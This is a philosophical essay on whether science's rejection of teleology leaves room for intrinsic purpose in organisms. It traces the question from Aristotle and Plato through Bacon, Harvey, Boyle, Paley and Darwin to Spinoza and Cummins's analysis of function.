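# Whether Modern Science's Rejection of Teleology Leaves Room for Intrinsic Purpose

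## Final causes, and what makes a purpose intrinsic

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by the end, goal or purpose it serves. The word also names the supposed fact that things have such ends. Such explanations are ordinary in human affairs, as when we say that she went out for milk or that the shelf is there to hold books. Purpose in nature is harder to account for, because hearts and roots look as if they are for something, yet most biologists hold that nobody planned them, and physicists and chemists explain things without mentioning ends. Biologists have kept talking about natural purposes, though for these reasons it is commonly believed that modern science gave them up some centuries ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) gives examples from William Harvey on the heart in 1616 to recent work on whether early feathers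 served for display or for warmth, and describes wide agreement that biology cannot do without such notions.

Modern science may have rejected only the idea that an outside designer gives things their purposes, or it may also have rejected the idea that living things have purposes of their own.

### Four answers to "why"

The debate takes its vocabulary from Aristotle, who holds in *Physics (Selections)* that we do not know a thing until we grasp why it is so, and that there are four kinds of answer. The material cause of a house is the bricks and beams it comes from and still consists of. Its formal cause is the arrangement that makes them a house rather than a heap. Its efficient cause, the source of the change, is the builder, or more exactly the art of building that he uses. Its final cause is shelter, the purpose for which the house exists. All four answers are true together. Calling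 them all "causes" stretches ordinary English, and Gelber, in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology*, notes that some scholars once preferred to speak of four "becauses", though fewer do now.

Aristotle's example of a final cause is a man walking for the sake of his health. This case is easy to understand because a man can intend to be healthy. It is harder to explain how the same kind of cause applies to teeth, leaves and embryos, which intend nothing.

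### The ship-building art in the wood

Chapter 8 of the second book of Aristotle's *Physics* opens with the case against purpose in nature. Rain falls because vapour rises, cools and must come down as water. It does not fall in order to make the corn grow or to spoil the crop on the threshing floor, though it may do either. Similarly, the front teeth may come up sharp and the back ones broad by necessity, and their fitness for biting and grinding may be a coincidence. Animals whose parts happened to suit them survived and the others perished, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles supposed his "man-faced ox-progeny" did. This looks a good deal like natural selection, though it doesn't explain inheritance or gradual change.

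Aristotle replies that teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, and the results of chance do not. Since he holds that things happen either by coincidence or for an end, he concludes that teeth come up for an end. This argument is shaky, because frequent rain in winter is regular too, and he himself uses it as an example of what nobody ascribes to chance. Either winter rain also falls for an end, or he has skipped a third possibility, regular necessity. Johansen, in *From Craft to Nature*, gives the argument a better form. On his reading, Aristotle is explaining why *good* results come about regularly, which heating and cooling do not explain. That argument was reasonable for its time, and it stays reasonable until somebody finds another explanation of regular usefulness, as Darwin claimed to have done.

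The rest of the chapter relies on a comparison between nature and craft. Builders take one step for the sake of the next, and a growing plant also goes through ordered steps to a regular finish. Swallows make nests and spiders make webs without inquiry, and plants send their roots down, not up, for nourishment. Craftsmen also make mistakes, as when a doctor pours the wrong dose, and Aristotle thought a monstrous birth was the same sort of mistake, a failure to reach an end. A stone that rolls left instead of right has not failed at anything, but anyone who says that a malformed heart has gone wrong is applying a standard to it. Philosophers call the existence of such a standard normativity, and a theory of natural purpose has to explain where the standard comes from.

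Aristotle rejects the objection that the comparison fails because builders think about what they are doing and seedlings do not. He calls it absurd to deny purpose merely because we do not see anyone deliberating. "Art does not deliberate", he adds, and if the ship-building art were in the wood, the wood would turn into ships by nature. His favourite illustration is "a doctor doctoring himself: nature is like that". The doctor's skill works on the body it belongs to. The likeness is imperfect, as he admits in an earlier chapter, because the doctor only happens to be his own patient, whereas it is no accident that an oak is what its own growth produces.

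The remark about art seems strange, since shipwrights plainly do deliberate, and *Aristotle on nature, deliberation, and purposiveness* (Coope, 2021) treats it as a puzzle. Johansen's solution is that a craft's methods are settled in advance. A baker may wonder how much longer to let the dough rise on a cold day, but she does not work out afresh how to make bread, and the better she knows her trade, the less she has to think. If so, craftsmen deliberate about how to fit the craft to the occasion, while the regular steps towards the end come from the craft itself.

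Broadie (2009), in *Nature and craft in Aristotelian teleology*, describes a once common objection that it makes no sense to say X happens in order that Y should happen unless thoughts or desires connect the two. *Unseating the Craftsman* (2023), which defends Aristotle against Broadie, summarises her own view as being that one can take the psychology out of Aristotle's comparison of nature to craft, but only by removing so much from craft that it is hardly recognisable. Johansen reports another worry, from David Charles, that a conscious agent can notice that circumstances have changed and reach the goal by another route, while an unconscious process may run blindly on. This seems to me a difference of degree in some organisms and a real gap in others.

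Some organisms change route when conditions change, so they differ less from a conscious agent than Charles's contrast suggests.

Even if the comparison works, it shows only that purpose without deliberation is conceivable, not how an end can explain anything when no mind intends it. Gelber rules out two answers, since Aristotle believed neither in a designer who assigns ends nor in causes that act from the future. One influential reading appeals to potentials. An acorn has an internal potential for an oak, and its growth is for the sake of the oak in the sense that it realises that potential. Critics reply that this turns the final cause into a feature of the efficient cause, and some of them hold that an end explains because it is good. Gelber doubts that an end's goodness can explain anything where there is no rational agent to respond to it. She also thinks the critics picture efficient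 causes in a modern way, as colliding billiard balls, whereas Aristotle's efficient causes were already sources of specific changes.

### Plato's craftsman

Before Aristotle, Greek thinkers who saw purpose in the world generally attributed it to a mind. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman, the Demiurge, makes the cosmos. As Johansen explains, the cause of the cosmos is his wish that everything be as good as possible. The Demiurge copies an eternal model, the Forms, and uses what fire, water and the other elements do by necessity. In Plato's optics, fire streaming from the eyes makes sight possible, but we have eyes because of the good that sight does us.

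Aristotle kept more of Plato's teleology than the usual contrast between them suggests. Both thought that an end can make certain materials necessary, as an axe needs a bronze or iron blade to split wood. But Aristotle explained natural ends without Plato's craftsman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Plato's ends as dependent on a mind and external to the creature, and Aristotle's as immanent, meaning that both the goal and the impetus towards it are within the creature.

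Aristotle's biology explains animals' parts by immanent ends. Gelber works through his explanation of why birds of prey have eyelids. These birds hunt from high up, so they need sharp sight. Aristotle believed that sharp sight requires moist eyes, which are easily injured, so the birds have eyelids. The explanation appeals only to the bird's own life. Aristotle did not think that everything has a purpose, however. He held that eye colour need not be for anything and that bile is a useless residue.

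Scholars still dispute how purely internal these ends are. Aristotle says that a thing is better a certain way "not simply, but in relation to the being of each thing". James Lennox named this the "basic teleological axiom", and many take it to mean that an animal's parts serve that animal. But in the *Politics* Aristotle writes that plants are for the sake of animals and animals for the sake of humans. Bodnár (2005), in *Teleology across natures*, examines attempts by Mohan Matthen and David Sedley to explain such cases by giving the universe a nature of its own. Gelber finds few such cases in the biological works. Lauzon (2023), in *Instrumental Relations in Aristotle's Intrinsic Teleology*, objects that Lennox and others went too quickly from "no designer" to "no purpose beyond the individual kind". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, thinks Aristotle divided organisms cleanly from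 artefacts, but cites Charlotte Witt for a contrary view.

### A knife, an oak and a sugar beet

A knife's purpose, cutting, is extrinsic because a maker or user gives it that purpose. An oak's purpose, if it has one at all, is intrinsic. It grows, repairs itself and sets seed through its own activity, and nobody has to assign it these ends. Nahas warns against confusing intrinsic purpose with the metaphysician's "intrinsic property", which a thing has independently of outside forces. An oak's purposes could be intrinsic even though it needs rain and light.

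The word still covers too much. Lauzon finds four things that scholars mean when they call Aristotle's teleology intrinsic, and for the present subject they reduce to three questions:

- Where does the end come from?
- Whose good does it serve?
- Where does the activity lie that directs the thing towards it?

A knife's purpose depends on things outside the knife in three ways. The cutler chose the end, the cook rather than the knife benefits from its sharpness, and the cook's hand directs it. An oak, at least on Aristotle's view, is itself the source of its end, the beneficiary, and what does the directing. Because the three answers agree in each example, it is easy to mistake the three questions for one.

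Kochan's *Animism and natural teleology from Avicenna to Boyle* describes less neat cases. A shipwright moves wood, which contributes no movement of its own. A physician assists a body that is already healing. An arborist trains a tree that grows by itself. In each case, someone's art supplies a purpose from outside, but how much of the movement comes from within varies.

A sugar beet spends its first year storing sugar in its root and its second year using that sugar to flower and set seed. Since the late eighteenth century, breeders have selected beets for sweetness, and farmers harvest them at the end of the first year. Beets stored sugar before anyone bred them, but the purpose of storing *this much* came from the breeders. The harvested plant never flowers, so the sugar benefits the people who eat it. The directing activity is still the plant's own, because its leaves make the sugar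 and its tissues carry it down to the root. If the farmer misses a row, those beets flower the next summer and the sugar benefits them instead, even though their ancestry and the way they work are the same as those of the harvested beets.

If Plato's Demiurge made a creature for the creature's own benefit, its end would come from outside, but its good and its activity would be its own. So an argument against a designer bears directly on where a thing's end comes from, but doesn't settle whether its good and its activity are its own. Defenders of intrinsic purpose also mean different things by it. Kant looked to the way an organism's parts are means and ends for one another, while followers of Thomas Aquinas place ends in a thing's nature and trace that nature back to God.

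### Functions, goals and the direction of evolution

Purposes also differ in what they belong to. A function belongs to a part or trait, as pumping blood belongs to the heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly want an account of function to be explanatory, to distinguish functions from lucky uses (noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for), and to allow for malfunction. A goal, in the sense used here, belongs to a whole organism. A mammal, for example, keeps its temperature steady in heat and cold by compensating for disturbances. Its heart contributes to this without pursuing a goal itself.

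A goal of evolution would be an end towards which the whole history of life is heading, such as greater complexity or human beings. Hearts can have functions, and mammals can have goals, even if evolution has no goal. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in present conditions, which is how cave fish lost their eyes. A biologist can therefore deny that evolution is heading anywhere and still hold that eyes are for seeing.

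The claim that science rejected teleology can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, scientists rejected only external design, the idea that a mind outside nature gave organisms their ends. This leaves open whether organisms have ends of their own. On the wide reading, scientists rejected purpose altogether, so an acorn no more grows for the sake of becoming an oak than rain falls for the sake of the corn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that Darwin's theory removed external, Platonic teleology from evolutionary biology, but continuing disagreement over whether Darwin's own explanations are teleological.

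Besides Darwin, supporters of the wide reading can cite the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1988 listed four reasons why teleological notions remain controversial: they seem to require a special life force, to need causes that work backwards in time, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, or to attribute minds to things that have none. Aristotle's ends, as Gelber interprets them, need neither backward causes nor minds. It is less clear whether an inner source of change differs from a life force, and anyone who wants to keep intrinsic purpose on the narrow reading has to answer that objection.

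## What early modern science and Darwin each rejected

The claim that science gave up purpose usually rests on two episodes. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers (the scientists of the time) tried to keep purposes out of physics. Many also rejected the idea that unthinking things have purposes of their own, though they still believed that God had designed those things. In 1859 Charles Darwin published an explanation of adaptation that needs no designer, which removed the main reason for believing in one.

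### Bacon's complaint

In 1623 Francis Bacon, the English statesman who campaigned to reform the sciences, wrote the most quoted line against final causes, that the inquiry into them "is a barren thing, or as a virgin consecrated to God". He is sorting kinds of knowledge by their practical results. Knowledge of physical causes gives us machines, while knowledge of purposes gives us no technique. Knowledge of what he calls forms, the few simple natures such as heat and density that make up everything else, would give us power over any material. Lucas John Mix, quoted in Science-Education-Research's *final causes are like virgins consecrated to God*, thinks Bacon probably meant that knowledge of purposes has the highest worth but no practical use. Darwin and his ally T. H. Huxley later spoke of "barren virgins" to dismiss final causes as pointless.

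Bacon objects more harshly to purposes in physics. He thinks people who learn that eyelashes are a fence for the eyes, or that clouds are there to water the earth, tend to stop there and never find out what makes hair grow or rain fall. He likens these explanations to remoras, the fish that sailors believed could hold back a ship. For this reason he rates Democritus, the ancient atomist who left purposes out, above Plato and Aristotle as a student of physical causes. But he also says that final causes are "not false", and he wants to move them from physics to metaphysics. He sees no conflict between explaining eyelashes by their protection of the sight and explaining them by the tendency of hair to grow around moist openings.

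Bacon blames Aristotle more than Plato because, in his view, Aristotle put nature in God's place by filling it with ends, and so had no need of a God. Bacon thinks God shows greater wisdom if natural things carry out his plans without any sign of the plans in them, just as a politician is cleverer if he uses people who don't know what he is up to. So Bacon accepts God's ends but objects on religious grounds to ends that belong to nature itself.

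### Harvey's valves

The physician William Harvey published his discovery of the circulation of the blood in 1628. McDonough's *Not Dead Yet* (2020) uses this discovery as a counterexample to Bacon. Physicians at the time still followed Galen, who in the second century had described two separate systems of vessels. The veins slowly carried dark blood, which the body made from food, out to nourish the flesh, while the arteries carried bright blood from the heart. The organs used up the blood that reached them, so none had to come back.

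Anatomists before Harvey knew that veins contain valves, and Galen's followers thought the valves stopped blood from collecting in the lower parts of the body. Harvey noticed that the valves of the jugular vein in the neck point downwards when a person is standing, so they can't be there to hold blood up. He found that, in general, the valves let blood move towards the heart and stop it from moving away, and he concluded that this is their use. Since the veins could not carry blood out to the limbs, the arteries had to do it. The chemist Robert Boyle, who met Harvey late in Harvey's life, reported that Harvey came to this idea because he could not believe that so provident a cause as nature had placed so many valves "without design".

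Harvey also calculated how much blood the heart moves. He supposed that it sends out one dram at each beat, that the valves stop the blood from returning, and that the heart beats over a thousand times in half an hour. A dram is an eighth of an apothecary's ounce, so a thousand beats move about 3.9 kilograms, which Harvey says is more than the whole body contains. By modern measurements an adult has about five litres, so a thousand of Harvey's drams would fall a little short. But a resting heart beats about two thousand times in half an hour and pushes out nearly twenty times Harvey's dram at each beat. Nobody eats enough to make that much new blood every half hour, so the same blood must be circulating.

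Harvey's multiplication does not rely on purposes. McDonough still treats it as teleological, because Harvey supports the figures by remarking that nature, which "makes nothing in vain", would not have made the ventricles and great vessels so large for no reason. That remark adds little to the arithmetic. The valves are a better example of teleological reasoning, because asking what they were for led Harvey to a new belief about which way the blood flows.

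If Boyle's report is accurate, Harvey thought the direction of the valves was worth explaining because he thought they must be useful for something. A follower of Bacon could answer that a valve's one-way action is a mechanical fact, and that anyone who noticed it could work out the rest without mentioning purposes. That is true of the finished proof, but less convincing as an account of how Harvey found it. Bacon charged that inquiries into purpose are barren. As McDonough points out, a defender only has to show that some appeals to purpose are useful.

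Some of Harvey's contemporaries, including Thomas Hobbes and René Descartes, read him as abandoning final causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports this reading. Harvey never claimed to know the final cause of the circulation as a whole, and he liked mechanical comparisons, such as that of a swelling artery to a glove being blown into. But one can know what a valve does for the circulation without knowing what the circulation does for the animal, and that seems to have been roughly Harvey's position.

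The example supports purpose in general more than it supports intrinsic purpose. Harvey calls nature "perfect and divine", and the historian James Lennox thinks Harvey's comparison of nature with art is closer in spirit to Plato than to Aristotle. Harvey would have made the same discovery from the valves whether their use came from a divine plan or from the animal's own nature.

### Descartes, Boyle and bodies that know nothing

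Descartes objected to final causes for a different reason. In the *Meditations* (1641), he argues that they are useless in physics because God's nature is immense and ours is weak, so it is rash to suppose that we can discover God's purposes. Spinoza went further and denied that God has purposes at all. Descartes takes for granted that any end in nature would be one of God's. If an oak had an end of its own, we would discover it by studying oaks, without needing to know God's mind.

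Descartes had ruled out such ends for a different reason. Aristotelians explained growth and nourishment by a "vegetative soul", which directs these processes without thinking. According to the historian Dennis Des Chene, in a passage Kochan quotes, Descartes rejected this soul and argued that any change directed at an end requires cognition. On this view, a plant's growth either has no end or has one that belongs to some other being that can think.

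Boyle held a similar view of unthinking things but did not share Descartes's caution about God's ends. In his *Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688) he replies to two groups. The Epicureans thought that the world had come about by chance, so there were no ends to look for. The Cartesians thought that God's ends were too sublime for us to find. Boyle answers that we can't know all of God's ends but may well know some. He argues that the eye is very good for seeing and for almost nothing else, and that an animal badly needs to see. He doubts that any thoughtful person can believe that the eye was not meant for seeing.

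Boyle thought such reasoning helped anatomists too. Many writers had thought that the lens was the part of the eye that sees. The physiologist Christoph Scheiner argued that the lens lacks several things needed for this function and that the retina has most of them. Boyle also found ends in the universe as a whole, in the heavenly bodies, in the provision of plants and animals for human use, and in the parts of animals, which serve "the welfare of the whole animal". So for Boyle, an animal's organs work for the animal's own good, but God gave them this purpose.

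His case against ends that bodies have by themselves can be set out in five steps:

1. To act for an end, a thing must know the end.
2. Bodies without minds know nothing.
3. So they do not act for ends of their own.
4. Yet many of them behave as regularly as if they did.
5. So some intelligent being directs them, and that being is God.

Boyle says that an unthinking thing can still serve an end, but that in such cases only "a remoter agent, that is intelligent" intends the end (*Disquisition*, quoted in McDonough 2011, *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy*). He also had a religious motive. He thought it dangerous to credit nature with intelligence and government, because this takes from God some of the gratitude people owe him.

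Kochan objects to the first step. Boyle gives his readers only two options: either nature acts knowingly, or it acts blindly, moved by a superior being. He leaves out Aristotle's view that a living body can direct itself towards an end without thinking about it. An Aristotelian denies the first step, so Boyle cannot use it to refute him. Boyle knew of the missing option, since in 1686 he mentioned the opinion of "philosophers" that an animal's soul, which is neither rational nor incorporeal, builds the animal's body in the womb. Kochan argues that Boyle had adopted Descartes's psychology, in which a soul is by definition rational, and therefore took the Aristotelians to be saying that matter thinks. Kochan allows that begging the question may be no great fault in an author whose aim was to defend religion, but it is a fault if we want to know whether plants have ends.

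John Buridan, who taught philosophy in fourteenth-century Paris, gives a better argument for the first step. He imagines an old woman who says she is going to church for the sake of hearing mass. The mass takes place after her walk, so it can't be the cause of her walk. She should say she goes because she *intends* to hear mass, since she has that intention before she sets out. A seedling has no intentions, so if it grows for the sake of becoming a tree, something else already in it must cause its growth, as the intention causes the woman's walk.

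Aristotelians say that the seedling's form or inner potential does this. Boyle's argument fails without a reply to that answer, even though the answer may only give the problem a name. Buridan's old woman helps explain why so many people found Boyle's first step obvious.

### How much changed

Historians disagree about how much the scientific revolution changed views of purpose in nature. Steven Shapin and Peter Dear say that the new experimenters rejected the inner ends that Aristotelians attributed to natural things. Margaret Osler thinks they reinterpreted final causes, seeing nature as the work of a divine craftsman rather than as many natures with ends of their own. She also thinks, as Kochan reports, that Boyle let an inner end back into his physics without noticing. Her example is what Boyle called the spring of the air. He compared the particles of air to the hairs of a fleece and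 said that, when squeezed, they "endeavour" to unbend through a power that each has because of its structure.

Laurence Carlin replies that Boyle could explain this endeavour mechanically. Carlin also claims, more boldly, that Aristotelians from Avicenna in the eleventh century onwards had already stopped attributing ends to unthinking things. If so, Boyle believed in final causes "in precisely the same way" as they did, and there was no transition for historians to explain.

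Kochan rereads the medieval authors and finds that Carlin has oversimplified them. Avicenna gives the example of a man absent-mindedly fiddling with his beard to show that purpose doesn't require deliberate thought. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, does compare natural things to an arrow that an archer aims, which sounds like Boyle. But he adds that the arrow's direction comes from the archer and is foreign to the arrow, whereas what creatures receive from God makes up their natures. On Kochan's reading, the acorn's power to become an oak comes from God and still belongs to the acorn. Boyle's view did not allow for a power of that kind. Kochan sees a slow and uneven change between Avicenna and Boyle, with Boyle's theology and experimental work in tension.

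Among medieval authors, Carlin's claim fits Buridan fairly well. It also fits William of Ockham, who, on McDonough's account in *Heyday*, thought that unthinking things have ends only as tools do. It does not fit Aquinas. So the rejection of inner ends was well under way before the new physics, and McDonough traces it largely to theology. The mechanists still explained wings and gills by the good that God saw in them. They allowed that a rock or a wing has causal powers of its own, but held that it has an end only through its relation to a mind. Medieval Aristotelians had generally thought that purposes explained at least as much as efficient causes did, and the mechanists gave up this view for unthinking things.

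The spring of the air is weaker evidence that inner ends survived. Kochan counts it as partly purposive because the air has an inner power that pushes in a definite direction. But the air does not benefit from expanding, and air that stays compressed has not failed at anything. The example gives a reason to accept inner ends only to someone who already believes that every natural power has an end.

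Most investigators of nature still believed that God had filled the world with purposes. In *Not Dead Yet*, McDonough judges that the doubts of Bacon, Descartes and Spinoza persuaded few people at the time. In the next century, Pierre Maupertuis even argued for God's existence from a principle of mechanics.

### Paley's watch and Darwin's answer

The clergyman William Paley gave this view its best-known form in his *Natural Theology* (1802). Someone who finds a stone on a heath may suppose that it has always lain there, but someone who finds a watch will conclude that it had a maker, because its parts have the shapes and positions they need to tell the time, and small changes would stop it working. He will conclude this even if he has never seen anyone make a watch and even if this one keeps poor time. Paley finds the same fitting of parts to a use in eyes and joints, and concludes that they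 too had a maker. He adds that if the watch produced further watches as it ran, we would only admire the first watch's designer more.

Paley relied on the premise that only a mind can fit parts to a use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the design argument the best explanation of adaptation available before Darwin. Darwin offered another explanation, natural selection, which depends on organisms reproducing. Paley had imagined a watch that could also reproduce.

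An eye could evolve from a patch of light-sensitive skin on a small animal. The patches differ slightly between animals, and the young tend to inherit their parents' kind. More young hatch than can survive. An animal whose patch lies in a shallow pit can tell roughly where a shadow is coming from, so it escapes predators a little more often and leaves more young. After many generations, most of the population has pits. Deeper pits then give an advantage, followed by a narrower opening and later a clear covering that gathers light. Each change has to be useful when it appears. Darwin noted that living animals have eyes of many grades, from very simple ones upwards. Such a series ends in an eye whose parts fit together for seeing, though nobody designed it.

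Darwin took breeding as his model. Sugar beet breeders aimed for sweeter roots, but in the wild a variation spreads without foresight, because of what it does for the organisms that have it. The fit between an eye and seeing is therefore no longer good evidence for a designer, because natural selection would also produce it. This does not prove that there is no God, since a believer can say that God chose the laws under which eyes evolve.

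### Did Darwin end teleology or renew it?

Darwin's supporters disagreed about what his theory meant for teleology. Huxley wrote in 1864 that teleology, as commonly understood, had received its deathblow from Darwin. In 1874 the Harvard botanist Asa Gray praised Darwin for bringing teleology back into natural science, and Darwin wrote to say how much the remark pleased him.

Huxley and Gray meant different things by "teleology". Huxley meant Paley's view that a creator made each organ for its use. He later allowed for a "wider teleology", in which someone might have intended the whole course of nature from the start. Gray meant that naturalists once again had a good reason to ask what each part of an organism is for. He also suggested that God guides variation along beneficial lines. Darwin disagreed, and gave the example of a man who builds a house from stones that have fallen off a cliff.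 Every stone's shape has causes, but the stones did not break as they did so that the man could build with them.

The argument resumed in the twentieth century. In his 1984 introduction to Darwin's book on orchids, the biologist Michael Ghiselin credited Darwin with "getting rid of teleology" and giving biologists a different approach to adaptation in its place. Lennox replied in 1993 with "Darwin Was a Teleologist", pointing out that Darwin wrote of "final causes" in his early notebooks and continued to do so all his life. Ghiselin answered that Darwin's language may look teleological but his thinking is not. He has a point, since people also say that the sun rises without believing that it moves around the Earth.

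Darwin's practice is better evidence of what he rejected than his vocabulary. Primroses come in two forms, one with a long style and low anthers and the other with a short style and high anthers. Darwin crossed them by hand and found that a flower sets more seed with pollen from the opposite form. He concluded that the two forms serve to promote crossing between different plants, which explains them by what they do. The geneticist Francisco Ayala argued from 1970 onwards that such explanations are teleological and also fully compatible with ordinary causes. In his view, natural selection produces organs that serve ends, though selection itself has no aim.

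Ghiselin can accept all the facts about the primroses. Plants that crossed left more descendants, so the two forms spread by ordinary causes working forwards in time. He and Lennox disagree about whether this history makes crossing what the two forms are for, or replaces talk of what things are for with something better. More facts about primroses wouldn't settle that, and the selected-effect theorists later tried to settle it with a theory of function. Lennox seems to be right about what Darwin thought he was doing, but that leaves open whether Darwin was justified in thinking so.

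### Orthogenesis

Around 1900 many palaeontologists believed in orthogenesis, a rival to Darwin's theory which held that an inner tendency drives a line of descent along a fixed course, whether or not the changes are useful. They cited horses, whose fossils seemed to show a steady reduction from several toes to one, and the giant deer known as the Irish elk, whose antlers had supposedly kept growing until they drove the species extinct. Some versions of orthogenesis were hardly teleological. Theodor Eimer, who popularized the word, appealed to laws of growth rather than a goal, and it is difficult to see a drive towards extinction as purposeful.

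Orthogenesis, the theory that an inner bias in variation steers evolution, failed for reasons that had little to do with Paley. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher argued that mutations are far too rare for such a bias to push a population in any direction against even weak selection. In the 1940s the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that the horse family looks like a branching bush, in which some branches kept three toes and some became smaller. Steady selection could account for the long trends that remained.

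This defeated the idea that evolution as a whole has inner goals, but it did not affect the case for inner goals in individual development. Unlike the fossil horse lineages, an embryo goes through much the same stages as its parents did and usually reaches the same result.

### Mayr's four worries

Biologists went on distrusting purpose long after they had stopped arguing with Paley, for the four reasons that Mayr listed in 1988.

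In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea-urchin embryo and found that each could grow into a complete, smaller larva. He reasoned that half a machine could not turn itself into a whole one, so no machine could explain the result. He proposed a non-physical agent instead and called it "entelechy", a term from Aristotle. The philosopher Henri Bergson proposed a comparable force, the *élan vital*. Such vital forces predict nothing beyond the facts they were invented to explain, and biologists have since learned a good deal about how the cells of an embryo affect one another. The failure of vital forces rules out intrinsic purpose only if intrinsic purpose requires something more than organised matter.

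Buridan's example of the old woman illustrates the problem of backward causation. A future oak cannot cause a seedling to grow upwards, just as a future mass cannot cause someone to go to church. Explanations by natural selection avoid this problem because they cite what a trait did for ancestors. An explanation that cites the seedling's own goal has to avoid it in some other way.

Mayr's worry about mechanism depends on explanations by purpose bringing in a vital force or a cause from the future, either of which would conflict with physics. Without them, it is hard to see where the conflict lies. The valves in a vein work by simple obstruction, and one can describe exactly how while also saying that they keep blood moving towards the heart. Bacon made the same point about eyelashes.

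The remaining worry is about minds, because saying that a root seeks water sounds like saying that it wants water. Mayr thought he could keep goal-directed language in biology and explain it by a genetic programme, with no wanting involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes the complaint, recorded by Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff in 1995, that nobody can test claims about purpose. This seems wrong for the functions of organs. Galen's followers made a claim about what the valves in the veins are for, and the valves in the neck were evidence against it.

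The worry about minds repeats Boyle's first step, that a thing must know an end to act for it. People who think science has shown that nature has no purpose often combine this step with Darwin's result. They argue that if only a knowing being can have an end or give one, and no knowing being shaped the eye, then the eye is not for anything. The argument is valid, but Darwin supports only the second premise. Descartes and Boyle more or less assumed the first, and Buridan's example shows at most that something already present must play the role of an intention. So a person can accept all of Darwin's theory and still think that oaks have ends of their own.

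Darwin's theory proves neither that organisms have intrinsic purposes nor that they lack them. Valleys and snowflakes had no designer, yet hardly anyone concludes that they must have purposes of their own. A river cutting its valley down towards sea level and a seedling growing into an oak both move steadily towards a particular state, so anyone who believes in intrinsic purpose has to explain why the seedling's growth has a purpose if the river's cutting has none.

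## The view that purposes are only read into nature

Some people think that neither the river nor the seedling has a purpose. They accept that seedlings grow in an orderly way and that hearts pump blood, but they deny that the growing or the pumping is *for* anything. On their view, our strong impression of purpose comes from something about us.

### Spinoza on where final causes come from

The classic statement of the view, the appendix to the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677), begins by explaining why people believe in purposes. Spinoza argues that everyone is born ignorant of the causes of things but aware of wanting what is useful. People understand their own actions by the ends they have in mind, so when they ask about anything else, they are satisfied by an answer that gives an end. They find eyes useful for seeing, plants and animals for food, and the sun for light. Since they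 know they did not make these things, they infer that some ruler of nature made them for human use. Storms, earthquakes and diseases are no use to anybody, so people decide that the gods are angry, even though good and bad luck come to the pious and the impious alike.

This account of how the belief arose does not refute it, but Spinoza also gives separate arguments against it. He holds that everything follows from God's nature by necessity, so no purpose determines what happens. He thinks that a God who acted for an end would want something he lacked, and so would be imperfect. He also complains that belief in final causes reverses the order of nature by treating causes as effects and effects as causes. For example, we see because we have eyes, so saying that we have eyes in order to see treats the effect as the cause.

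Spinoza's best-known example is a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. Believers in purpose say that it fell in order to kill him. If someone answers that the wind was blowing and the man was walking that way, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was there. They keep asking until the other person runs out of causes and appeals to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

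The argument from necessity will persuade few people who don't already share his metaphysics. The complaint about reversed causes looks stronger, but it has little force against a designer, whose idea of seeing could exist before any eye did. It has more force against the claim that a seedling grows for the sake of an oak no one has in mind, where it amounts to Mayr's worry about causes that act from the future. McDonough reads the passage even more narrowly, as an attack on the idea that God acts for the sake of something good.

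Spinoza's remarks on failure bear more directly on natural purpose. Later in the *Ethics*, as McDonough explains, he says that people form a general idea of a kind of thing and treat it as a model. When something in nature doesn't match the model, they suppose that nature has failed. On this view, a malformed heart differs from our idea of a heart, and there is no further fact that it has gone wrong.

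### Cummins's analysis of function

Biologists know a great deal about causes and still talk about functions, so a modern follower of Spinoza needs to explain what they are doing when they talk this way. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) offers an explanation that does not require anything in nature to be for the sake of anything else.

Earlier philosophers, including Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, had assumed that stating the heart's function explains why the heart is there. Hempel saw that the heart's presence can't be deduced from its function, since an artificial pump would circulate the blood just as well. Nagel proposed that the organ is necessary for the result, but Cummins points out that a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste even though the right one could manage alone.

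He thinks the assumption itself is wrong and uses a sundial to show why. If someone asks why the upright piece is there, "to cast a shadow that tells the time" is a good answer, because it gives the reason someone put it there. Suppose instead that the upright is a fragment of a ruined building that happened to fall on a mosaic and stick. The local people have told the time by it for centuries, so telling the time is its function, but that is not why it is there. In his view, nobody put hearts where they are for a reason either, so their function can't explain their presence.

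What a function does explain, according to Cummins, is how a larger system manages to do something. A factory can make a car because each worker on the line does a simpler job and the jobs come in the right order. Each worker's function is the job that we mention when we explain how the line makes cars. His definition, slightly simplified, is this:

> The function of *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of how *s* can do G, if *x* can do F in *s* and the analysis correctly and suitably explains how *s* can do G partly by citing this ability of *x*.

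For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system and G is carrying food, oxygen and waste around the body. The usual explanation of how the system does this relies on the heart's ability to pump, so pumping is the heart's function relative to that explanation.

Cummins then tests the definition on the noise the heart makes. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds form a throbbing noise that speeds up and slows down. The heart's ability to beat at different rates explains the changes in tempo. This is also a true analysis of something the system can do, so the heart's function seems to be to make a throbbing noise.

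Cummins replies that some analyses are much more worth giving than others. An analysis is interesting if the parts do simpler things than the whole, if they do things of a different kind, and if they need a complicated arrangement to produce what the whole does. Squeezing muscle and one-way valves are far simpler than a system that supplies a whole body with oxygen, and they supply it only if they are connected properly. The noise of the system is little more than the noises of its parts added together, so there is hardly any point in talking about functions there. Cummins admits that this makes the difference a matter of degree, and that noise-making might sound like a natural function in another setting. If regular thumps explained how a baby settles on its mother's chest, it would be reasonable to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

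So a part has a function only relative to a capacity that some investigator wants to explain. The investigator can't make up the facts, since the heart must actually be able to pump and its pumping must help to move oxygen. But nothing in nature makes oxygen transport the capacity that matters. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can equally well analyse how a part contributes to disease or death. Some philosophers count this in favour of the approach, while others think it shows how far the approach is from what biologists do.

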